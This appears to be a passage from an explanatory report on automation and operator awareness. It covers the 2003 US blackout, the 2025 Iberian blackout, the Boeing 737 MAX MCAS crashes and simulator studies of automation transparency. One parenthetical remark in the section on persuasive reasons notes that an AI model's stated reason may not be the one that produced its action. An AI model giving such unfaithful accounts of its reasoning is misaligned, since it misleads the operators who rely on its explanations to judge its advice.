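An earlier warning would have given the operators more time, but they might not have used it well. By 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet nobody at FirstEnergy declared an emergency or cut off any customers in the 20 minutes that remained.

Cutting off customers, or load shedding, was the only step likely to have worked. The Task Force calculated that dropping 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout. NERC gave higher figures of 2,000 megawatts after the loss of Star–South Canton, or 2,500 after a substation failure at 15:59. These amounts are between 12% and 21% of the power FirstEnergy was supplying that afternoon. The company had no automatic system for load shedding and few remotely operated switches, so crews would have had to go out and do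 much of it by hand. Its operators also had no simulator training for emergencies. They might have managed with 48 minutes' notice, but neither inquiry tested how long the job would have taken.

FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees away from its power lines was as necessary to the blackout as the software failure. NERC counted something as a cause only if its absence could have broken the chain of events, and the tree problem met that standard. In calm weather, three such lines would almost never fail by chance within 40 minutes.

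FirstEnergy also did not check whether its grid could survive the next failure. Grid operators are supposed to keep the system able to lose any one line or generator safely, and to restore that ability within 30 minutes of a loss. Contingency analysis programs test this by simulating each possible loss in turn. FirstEnergy had such a program, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. It would have shown that the system was no longer safe after 15:05.

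MISO, the regional coordinator, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed, but it had its own silent failure. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs of MISO's computer model of the grid to fix an error, then forgot to switch them back on. Even after someone noticed, the model gave no usable answer because its data did not show that a line in another company's area was out. It worked fully again only at 16:04, two minutes before the loss of Sammis–Star. MISO did receive a signal when Harding–Chamberlin disconnected, but the signal showed only a change in a circuit breaker. Staff had to look up which line the breaker belonged to, and they did not find out until that evening.

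### Building one timeline from many clocks

The investigators had more than 10,000 files from dozens of companies. They needed to put over 800 events in order, most of them from the six minutes after 16:06. Many recorders timestamped each event, but their clocks were not synchronized.

Some of the timestamp errors were large. Investigators had to move the time of one recorded AEP call by exactly an hour, from 13:32 to 14:32, which suggests the clock was not on summer time. They moved a MISO call by 53 minutes, from 14:43 to 15:36, which would fit the same mistake on a clock that was also seven minutes fast. In that call, MISO warned FirstEnergy about an overload that appeared when the Hanna–Juniper line disconnected at 15:32. The uncorrected time put the warning 49 minutes before the line disconnected, so a reader would conclude that MISO had foreseen the trouble and that FirstEnergy had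 ignored the warning for an hour.

During the cascade, a clock error of even one second could make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose a line disconnects at 16:10:38.0 and a generator that depended on it shuts down half a second later. If the generator's clock is one second slow, it records the shutdown at 16:10:37.5, and the generator appears to have failed first and caused the line to disconnect. Investigators can correct this if both recorders captured the same earlier event, such as a dip in voltage. If the line's recorder shows the dip at 16:10:20.0 and the generator's shows it at 16:10:19.0, investigators add one second to every time from the generator's recorder.

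If each clock may be wrong by up to *e*, the order of two events is certain only when their recorded times differ by more than 2*e*. Dale–West Canton, a smaller line, failed two seconds before Sammis–Star and shifted more power onto it. If the clocks had been accurate only to within a second and a half, nobody could have proved from the recorded times alone which line failed first.

An accurate clock does not help if nobody knows what the recorded time refers to. Some power plants gave the time when a generator detected a problem, and others perhaps the time when it stopped supplying power, several seconds later. A handwritten log at FirstEnergy has an entry marked 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If an operator wrote it then, someone in the control room knew about the failure almost an hour and a half before the next recorded mention of it. NERC thought the operator had added the entry afterwards,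 and the Task Force could not determine when it was written.

NERC's rules already required companies to have recorders for investigating disturbances, but not to synchronize them. Both inquiries recommended synchronizing the recorders by GPS, whose satellites broadcast accurate time, and the Task Force wanted this for every type of facility whose data an investigation might need. Congress provided for mandatory grid rules in 2005. NERC's disturbance monitoring standard, PRC-002, now requires clocks on the equipment it covers to be within 2 milliseconds of universal time, so any two events more than 4 milliseconds apart will appear in the right order.

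### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel the following March. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, weak voltage control, and generators that disconnected as the voltage rose. The operators' difficulty was that parts of the grid had too few instruments, or none that sent them data. The panel found nothing like the frozen alarms in Ohio.

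Control-room operators in Spain and France noticed oscillations in the half hour before the collapse and acted to damp them. They had a much poorer view of small generators, such as rooftop solar panels. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, a trade-press summary of the report, lists this poor visibility among the main failures. According to manufacturers' data given to the investigators, many small solar installations switched themselves off because of high voltage. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* adds that this can happen even when the main transmission grid's voltage is within limits. An operator watching only the main grid could therefore see acceptable readings while local networks were losing generation.

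The grid also had too few phasor measurement units for the investigators to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes. These devices measure the grid many times a second and stamp each reading with GPS time. Ordinary readings, which North American control centres exchanged every two to four seconds in 2003, are too infrequent to show such oscillations. If voltage swings up and down once every two seconds, a reading every two seconds always catches it at the same point of the swing and shows a flat line. In 2004, NERC recommended phasor measurement units for monitoring wide areas of the grid.

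The panel depended on records held by others for the rest. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) describes extensive data collection from power plants, large users and the companies that run the transmission and local networks. It accompanied an earlier factual report, which took five months. Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid and had a place on the panel, denied any wrongdoing after the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

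Digital Substation reports that the panel called for three improvements to observability, meaning how much of the grid's state people can work out from its measurements: more phasor measurement units, automatic detection of oscillations, and a standard way for transmission and local network companies to share data after an incident. The first two could help operators during an event as well as investigators afterwards, but only if the warning comes early. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first major line failure and the point when the cascade could no longer be stopped. The final cascade in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, so only automatic voltage control could have stopped it once it began.

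## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function pilots had not been told about

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 hit the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, eleven minutes after takeoff from Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. In both cases, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed because their manuals and training did not mention it. Boeing told airlines about it after that crash, four months before the Ethiopian flight.

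### What MCAS did

A pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail. To avoid pulling or pushing constantly, the pilot also adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, with electric switches on the control wheel. Pilots call this trimming. If the stabilizer is far out of position, the column becomes very hard to move.

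The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses much of its lift. Boeing added MCAS to trim the nose down in those conditions. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the original design:

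1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only the one connected to the flight computer in charge of that flight.
3. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. Once the reading fell, it moved the stabilizer back.
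4. If a pilot pressed the trim switches, MCAS stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again.

Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim, so MCAS treated each restart as a new event. When the angle of attack really is high, lowering the nose reduces it and the cycle ends, but a sensor that reads 21° too high still gives a high reading in level flight, so the cycle continues.

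Undoing the movement also took longer than making it. By KNKT's figures, MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.25 units a second, on a scale of about 17 units, while the pilots' switches moved it about 0.20 units a second with the flaps retracted. The net effect is:

**change in trim = 0.20 × (seconds of pilot trim) − 0.25 × (seconds of MCAS)**

Pilots therefore had to trim for five seconds to cancel every four seconds of MCAS.

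Boeing also changed a safeguard that 737 pilots were used to. Normally, pulling the column back stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

### The alerts from one bad sensor

After warnings about speed and altitude kept returning on the Lion Air captain's display, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash. The replacement read 21° too high. The standard installation test should have revealed this, but KNKT could not establish the engineer's test result. The photographs the engineer offered as evidence were of another aircraft.

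The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to work out speed, altitude and the risk of a stall, so one false reading set off several alerts.

| What the pilots saw or felt | What it normally means |
|---|---|
| The control column shakes noisily (the "stick shaker") | The aircraft is close to a stall |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two pilots' airspeed readings differ by more than 5 knots |
| ALT DISAGREE | Their altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet |
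| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | A system that changes the weight of the column at high angles of attack has been running for over 30 seconds |
| The minimum and maximum speed markings merge on the captain's display | No speed is safe |

None of these alerts identified the sensor. An AOA DISAGREE message would have done so, because it appears when the two sensors differ by 10° or more for 10 seconds. Boeing intended the message to be standard, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

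Boeing reasoned that the message was supplementary and that its checklist gave pilots nothing to do. But on Flight 610 it would have appeared about ten seconds after liftoff, more than a minute and a half before MCAS first acted. It would probably have helped the mechanics even more. KNKT concluded that the previous crew would most likely have reported the message, and that the repair procedure for it would have led the mechanics to the faulty sensor.

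### The crew that stopped the trim

On the evening of October 28, another crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued throughout the 96-minute flight. The captain worked out that the left-side instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer. After the flaps came up, an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer found the control column too heavy to hold.

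After the third automatic nose-down movement, the captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a pilot's command. In the checklist for that fault, the crew sets two switches to CUTOUT to disconnect the trim motor. Doing so stopped the movements. A few minutes later the captain reconnected the motor, and the automatic trimming resumed almost at once. The captain disconnected it again, and the crew trimmed with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

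This crew stopped MCAS without knowing what it was, which is good evidence for the existing procedure, since it does not require a pilot to know why the stabilizer is moving. But the crew had a third pilot to help, and the captain had discussed the replaced sensor with the engineer before departure.

The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the two DISAGREE alerts and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta followed a procedure for one of the listed alerts, flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The procedures for the DISAGREE alerts did not require a check of the sensor's angle. The captain also filed an electronic safety report that described a trim system "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after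 the crash.

Investigators listed the incomplete log entry among the accident's contributing factors, according to findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. A complete entry might have led the mechanics to the fault. It is less clear that it would have helped the next crew, because the voice recorder captured no discussion of the problems the log did mention.

### Flight 610

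The stick shaker started at 6:20:35 a.m., as the nose wheel left the runway. The first officer soon asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, apparently to find out which display was right. The controller read the altitude from the radar screen, but the aircraft had transmitted that figure, so it was not an independent check.

At 6:21:37 the captain told the first officer to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not do them, and took until 6:25:17 to find the written checklist. In the meantime the flaps had fully retracted, and MCAS had trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS, though nobody in the cockpit knew it would. The crew later retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS restarted at 6:25:27, the same second the flaps were fully retracted.

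MCAS acted 21 times in the next five and a quarter minutes. By KNKT's timings, these activations lasted about 96 seconds in total, and the pilots countered them with about 122 seconds of nose-up trim. Cancelling four seconds of MCAS trim took five seconds of pilot trim, so this was very close to the amount needed, and the captain kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer read out the airspeed checklist, which the crew could not complete because one step required a stable, trimmed aircraft. After the crew reported a flight control problem, the air traffic controller gave them eight heading changes. They had not declared an emergency, so the controller did not give the flight priority.

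At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning the need to keep trimming. During the last minute MCAS ran for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed for only about 10 of them. The stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, where lower numbers mean a more nose-down setting. The first officer was eventually pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull. The aircraft hit the sea at about 6:32.

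KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing about the trimming. The captain may have been too busy, assumed that the first officer would notice the need to trim, or not realized how much trimming was going on. KNKT also criticized the crew's teamwork and noted that the first officer's training records showed earlier difficulty with aircraft handling and checklists. These weaknesses help explain why this crew failed where the previous one had succeeded, but an airliner's safety should not depend on an unusually good crew.

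### Flight 302 and the value of knowing

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. It described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause, and told pilots to use the runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches at CUTOUT. Boeing disclosed MCAS to airlines a few days later.

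On Flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° shortly after takeoff, 59° higher than the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes what followed. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. When MCAS trimmed the nose down again, the captain reversed all of that second movement but not the remainder of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

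Disconnecting the trim motor was the step the directive called for, but the stabilizer was still set nose-down when the crew did it. They had to keep pulling on the column, and they reported that manual trim was not working. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines remained at takeoff thrust. That made matters worse, because the air load on a tail rises with the square of speed, so flying 40% faster nearly doubles it. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed the electric trim working again, which suggests the crew had reconnected the motor. They made two very brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down for the last time.

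Knowing about the fault seems to have helped this crew recognize it. They used the cutout switches after two MCAS activations. The earlier Lion Air crew used them after three, and the crew of Flight 610 never used them, despite 26 activations after the flaps came up for the second time. In the time-budget formula, such knowledge mainly shortens the time to understand the fault and does not shorten the time needed to carry out the response. Here the crew also had to act in the right order, trimming the nose back up before switching off the electric trim. Three flights are too few to measure how much the knowledge helped, so the next section turns to simulator experiments.

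Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the bureau had left them out of the final report. French investigators, in BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023), also wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance. Even if MCAS was the main cause, such an analysis could explain why pilots who chose the right switches still lost control.

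### Boeing's three seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. The company reasoned that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and could then level the aircraft with the column alone or with the trim switches. If the movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure they had already memorized. By this reasoning, pilots did not need to know about MCAS, and one simple procedure for many faults would be easier to remember than a separate one for each. American certification rules also discourage clutter by barring manufacturers from including procedures for things outside the crew's control.

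The safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, according to the Indonesian findings quoted by AirInsight. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds. At 0.25 units a second, MCAS moves the stabilizer 0.75 units in three seconds and 2 units in eight. KNKT found the delay understandable because the pilots naturally reacted to the weight of the column by pulling on it before thinking of trimming.

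The fault also did not look much like a runaway stabilizer. MCAS stopped whenever a pilot pressed the trim switches, then waited five seconds before it could start again. The trim wheel often turns by itself during a normal climb, because an older function, the Speed Trim System, moves the stabilizer to help hold the aircraft's speed. Pulling back on the control column would have stopped the stabilizer on an earlier 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

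The NTSB focused on how Boeing had tested its assumptions. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that would trigger it. The test pilots therefore faced a turning trim wheel and a heavy control column without the stick shaker or the DISAGREE alerts, so the tests could not show whether pilots would choose the right procedure when all of these occurred together. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) reports KNKT's finding that the tests also left out repeated activations and MCAS's full range of movement. In a simulator session after the Lion Air crash, two activations that the pilot did not counter made the column too heavy to move.

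Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which determined how strict the design's safety requirements were. Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, so the NTSB did not treat the mistake as Boeing's alone. In seven recommendations, it asked the FAA to make manufacturers of all American airliners consider every alert that could accompany a failure, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report did not analyze what the pilots in the two crashes had done.

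The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over trim as separate safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counteract with the column. Boeing also added MCAS to the manuals and training, but the software changes are probably more reliable because they do not depend on a busy pilot diagnosing the problem correctly.

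### What the flight recorders kept

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements and control movements, and a cockpit voice recorder. Each keeps its recordings in a memory unit built to survive a crash. Searchers found the data recorder's memory unit from Flight 610 after three days. Finding the voice recorder's unit took 77 days because its underwater locator beacon had come off.

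The data recorder held 1,790 types of measurement from 19 flights totaling about 69 hours, so investigators could compare the accident flight with the previous evening's flight. They could also infer some things the recorder did not store directly. On the earlier flight, the data showed an automatic nose-down command but no stabilizer movement, which indicated that the crew had disconnected the motor. Other details, such as whether the FEEL DIFF PRESS light came on, were less certain because the recorder stored only the general caution signal that accompanied it.

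The flight data recorder was already storing a 21° difference between the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors on the runway, 19 seconds before the stick shaker started. The pilots had no way to see this difference. Even a working AOA DISAGREE alert would have stayed off until the aircraft was in the air, because the sensors are unreliable when the aircraft is standing still.

The voice recorder kept only the last 2 hours and 4 minutes, so by the time of the crash it had recorded over everything the previous crew said. That conversation would have been among the best evidence of how pilots recognize this fault without preparation. Investigators had to rely on the crew's memories instead.

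### When the recorders stop first

Flight recorders can survive a crash without having recorded the minutes before it. On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed with its wheels up at Muan, South Korea, after birds struck both engines. It slid off the runway into an embankment, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash, probably because the aircraft had lost the electrical power they ran on. Investigators had no recording of what the pilots said or which controls they moved as they decided how to land, so they had to use radio calls, video and the wreckage for those minutes.

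Since April 2010, the United States has required newly built airliners to have a backup power supply that runs the voice recorder and a cockpit microphone for about 10 minutes after the main power fails. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards, adopted a similar requirement for large aircraft built from 2018. The Jeju Air aircraft dated from 2009, before either requirement took effect. Such a backup could have preserved all four minutes of the pilots' conversation, but not their control movements, because the rules do not require it to power a separate data recorder.

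Data recorders must keep at least 25 hours, but for years voice recorders had to keep only two. ICAO's standard is now 25 hours of voice for large aircraft built since 2022, and an American law of May 2024 requires the same for new airliners and, by 2030, for those already in service. A 25-hour voice recorder on the Lion Air aircraft would still have held the earlier crew's conversation, because they had landed less than eight hours before the crash.

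## Simulator experiments: does showing operators more of the automation help?

The 737 MAX crashes suggest that operators need to see more of what a controller is doing, but a crash has no comparison group. In a simulator, researchers can give people the same fault with more or less information on the screen and compare how they perform. In most such experiments, the extra information helped, or at least did no harm. The main exception was an experiment in which professional crews supervised automation running a whole nuclear plant.

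Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. In telecommunications and remote control, a transparent system is one the user doesn't notice, while in human factors it is one whose workings the user can see. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, argue that MCAS was transparent in the first sense, and cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. The experiments below test transparency in the second sense.

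### Action, reason and prediction

Many of these experiments add information in three levels, following a model that US Army researchers developed for military software agents. As *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes them, Level 1 covers the automation's goals and proposed actions, Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that outcome is. The levels correspond to the operator's questions about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

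For the furnace in the first section, a Level 1 display would show that the controller has stopped the pump and shut the valve. A Level 2 display would also show that the controller did so because the pressure read zero. A Level 3 display would add that the controller will shut the valve again if anyone opens it.

Skraaning and Jamieson, who published the nuclear results described next, are sceptical of the model. With Joe, they found that designers put different things into the same level, even within one laboratory, so "Level 2" may not mean the same in two experiments. The levels are also cumulative, so a Level 3 display has more to read than a Level 2 display. If people do worse with Level 3, the cause could be the predictions or the added clutter.

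### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

The Halden laboratory in Norway, run by the institute IFE, has two simulators that each reproduce an entire nuclear plant. Professional crews operate the simulated plant from a control room while researchers in a gallery control the scenario and watch (IFE, 2021). *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators of this kind.

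The first two experiments dealt with small automatic devices throughout the plant. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at that moment. Controllers hold a temperature or pressure steady. Limitations and protections act when a value goes too high or too low, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. On a conventional display, operators mostly have to infer what these devices are doing from how the plant behaves. The new displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, had dedicated screens with details of controllers and programs, and announced in words what the automation was doing.

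In the third experiment, automation carried out the operating procedures for the whole plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) evidently describes the same experiment, run in 2009. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, and the operators were supposed to help when something failed. In one condition, crews worked in a conventional control room and could judge the automation's progress only from plant readings. In the other, they had two additional displays showing which step the automation had reached, its alerts, its list of coming actions, and its past and current activity.

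*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews transparency experiments and summarizes the results for each measure.

| Effect of the more transparent display | Experiments 1 and 2: small automatic devices | Experiment 3: automation running the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |
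| Noticing deviations, such as alarms | Better | Worse |
| Checking information | Better | Less often |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload, as rated by operators | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

Situation awareness improved in the second experiment, where the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but did not change in the first, where they reported only what had failed. This is some evidence that explaining reasons helps operators more than a fuller account of the automation's actions, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

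The results of the first experiment are less certain than the table suggests. An earlier paper, *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), describes two Halden experiments that appear to be the same ones. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, using a display with or without explicit feedback. The paper reports no clear effect on overall performance in the first experiment and a clear one in the second, after the team had improved the display. Skraaning and Jamieson have since reanalyzed many of the laboratory's old experiments, which may explain the more favourable result for the first experiment here. Reanalysis can find a real effect that was missed, but it also gives researchers more chances to find one by luck. The second experiment is better evidence because both papers report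 a benefit.

### Why the third experiment came out differently

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews in the third experiment did not have enough attention to watch both the plant and the agent running it. The separate displays may also have drawn their eyes away from the plant. This would explain why crews with more information noticed fewer deviations. Crews without the agent displays had only the plant readings to watch, and deviations appear in those readings.

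The separate screens can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments had some dedicated displays too. The kind of information may also have mattered. The agent displays mainly listed steps and actions, while the most successful messages in the second experiment gave the causes of failures. An operator who reads that the automation is on step 14 learns little about whether that step is appropriate.

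Jamieson and Skraaning's account of the 2009 experiment gives two more reasons for caution. The operators had no experience with automation that controlled an entire plant, so they may just have needed practice with it. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios in the same experiment, which makes any single effect harder to isolate.

Nobody has separated these explanations. That would require an experiment in which all crews use the same kind of automation and get the same information, but some see it beside the components and others on a separate screen. Until then, Skraaning and Jamieson seem right to conclude that designers can expect transparency to help with small automatic devices, but should be careful about assuming the same for an agent.

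### A convoy and an agent that gave its reasons

Complacency, in this research, means accepting what automation proposes without checking it enough. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested for the US Army whether people would be less complacent if the automation gave reasons for its proposals. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while also watching for targets. When a map icon showed a possible threat ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested another route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Some suggestions were wrong, so the researchers could measure complacency by counting the wrong ones that participants accepted.

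Each participant worked with one of three versions of the agent. The first gave no reasons, the second gave its reasons, and the third added information that could be interpreted in more than one way. In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but no information of their own about the alternative route.

In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), giving people the agent's reasons reduced complacency without slowing them down or adding to their workload, and they seemed to do better at spotting targets. Adding the ambiguous information brought the complacency back, and people also performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the agent.

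In the second experiment, participants could also see possible threats on the alternative route. Giving reasons now made little difference to complacency, presumably because people could check the agent's suggestions. They now rejected more of those suggestions, whichever version they had. The ambiguous information again seemed to encourage complacency, and people who received it decided faster. Weighing the extra information should have taken longer, so the shorter times suggest that they gave up on it and went along with the agent.

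The two experiments suggest that independent information about the situation can partly substitute for an explanation. This fits the furnace example, where the operator's best clue was the normal flow of water before the pump stopped. The controller's explanation of its own actions would not have included that clue.

### Twelve pilots and an emergency landing planner

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner is a program that recommends where to land when a flight cannot continue as planned. In an earlier simulator study, pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with it in very bad weather. But many pilots still preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather, and those who made poor choices for this reason tended to crash. The pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

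In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) showed 12 commercial pilots three versions of the planner's recommendations. The basic version gave facts about each airport and route. The second added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 34%. The third also gave reasons, for instance that the crosswind on the runway was too strong.

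Pilots reported more trust in the version with reasons than in the basic version, based on the sum of their ratings of eight statements. All 12 pilots preferred it. Their workload ratings did not change significantly, and neither did their confidence in their own choices, which was high throughout.

None of this shows that the pilots would have landed more safely. They clicked through slides with no time limit and did no flying. The study had no independent correct answer, and it measured how much the pilots agreed with the planner.

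In half of the scenarios, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's medical emergency, so the planner's top recommendation was not the best. The researchers compared how pilots and the planner ranked the possible landings, using a correlation in which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In these scenarios it was 0.20 with the basic version of the planner and 0.42 with the version that gave reasons. Between the same two versions, the pilots' agreement with the pooled ranking of the whole group fell from about 0.72 to 0.48. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the reasons had led some pilots to accept bad advice. Neither was statistically significant, and Ho and colleagues offered over-trust as only one possible explanation.

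### How reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

Giving a reason for advice can help people tell right advice from wrong, or it can make all advice more persuasive. In the second case, average performance can improve even though people follow wrong advice more often.

Suppose a program gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong (the numbers are invented). The program then adds a plausible reason to each one, and the operator becomes more willing to accept them all, including the 20 wrong ones.

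| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 60 | 6 | 60 + 14 = 74 |
| With reasons | 72 | 12 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

Accuracy has risen from 74% to 80%, but the operator accepts wrong advice twice as often. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, showing the reasons has increased the total harm.

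The result also depends on how often the program is right. If *p* is the share of its advice that is right, and the reasons raise acceptance of right advice by *r* and of wrong advice by *w*, then:

**change in accuracy = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*w***

In the example, *r* is 15 percentage points and *w* is 30, so accuracy improves as long as the program is right more than two thirds of the time. If a broken sensor makes the program right only half the time, accuracy falls by 7.5 points. An explanation that improves accuracy on an ordinary day could therefore reduce it in an emergency, when the advice is more likely to be wrong.

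People accept wrong advice partly because a wrong recommendation can come with a perfectly accurate reason. The furnace controller might display "Keep the valve shut: pressure is zero, so the pipe has probably burst." This is exactly how it reached its decision, and it makes sense to anyone who doesn't know that the sensor is broken. A more useful display would also show the normal flow of water before the pump stopped, which doesn't fit a burst pipe. (With an AI model, the stated reason may not even be the one that produced the action.)

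Experiments have found that transparency can help people judge automated advice, but can also bias them towards accepting it. In three of the studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, people with more transparent displays accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, which persuasion alone would not produce. But *Transparent Automated Advice* cites research in which transparency made people less accurate because it biased them towards agreeing. Researchers can tell the two effects apart only if they report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

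### Accuracy, speed, workload and awareness

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 studies published up to January 2021, over half of them military. The studies reported their statistics too incompletely and inconsistently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect, so the reviewers compared the direction of the results instead.

The best-supported benefit of transparency is accuracy. When people had to accept or reject proposals, most studies found that they made better decisions with more transparency, and the review found no study in which they made worse ones. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, for example, people chose between plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and the agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Performance and trust rose with transparency. More recently, *Adaptable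 Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) also found that transparency improved accuracy in a decision-aid task. It found no advantage in letting operators choose how much to see, compared with a fixed setting.

The evidence on response time is mixed. Among the reviewed studies of proposals, two found faster responses with more transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. People supervising automation more often responded faster with more transparency, as in the first two Halden experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The navigators took longer to understand the situation when the system showed its reasoning.

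When an operator has minutes to act, the extra reading helps only if it saves more time than it takes. The furnace operator needed four minutes to work out that the sensor was at fault. A display that took one minute to read would save a minute if the rest of the diagnosis then took two minutes, but it would add half a minute if the rest took three and a half.

Workload usually stayed the same or fell. Only two studies in the review found an increase. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, which may just mean that they were reading it. The other found an increase mainly in ratings of physical effort, which the paper attributes to the additional text. But Bond, a human factors researcher at Soar Technology, reports that participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, with no gain in performance or situation awareness.

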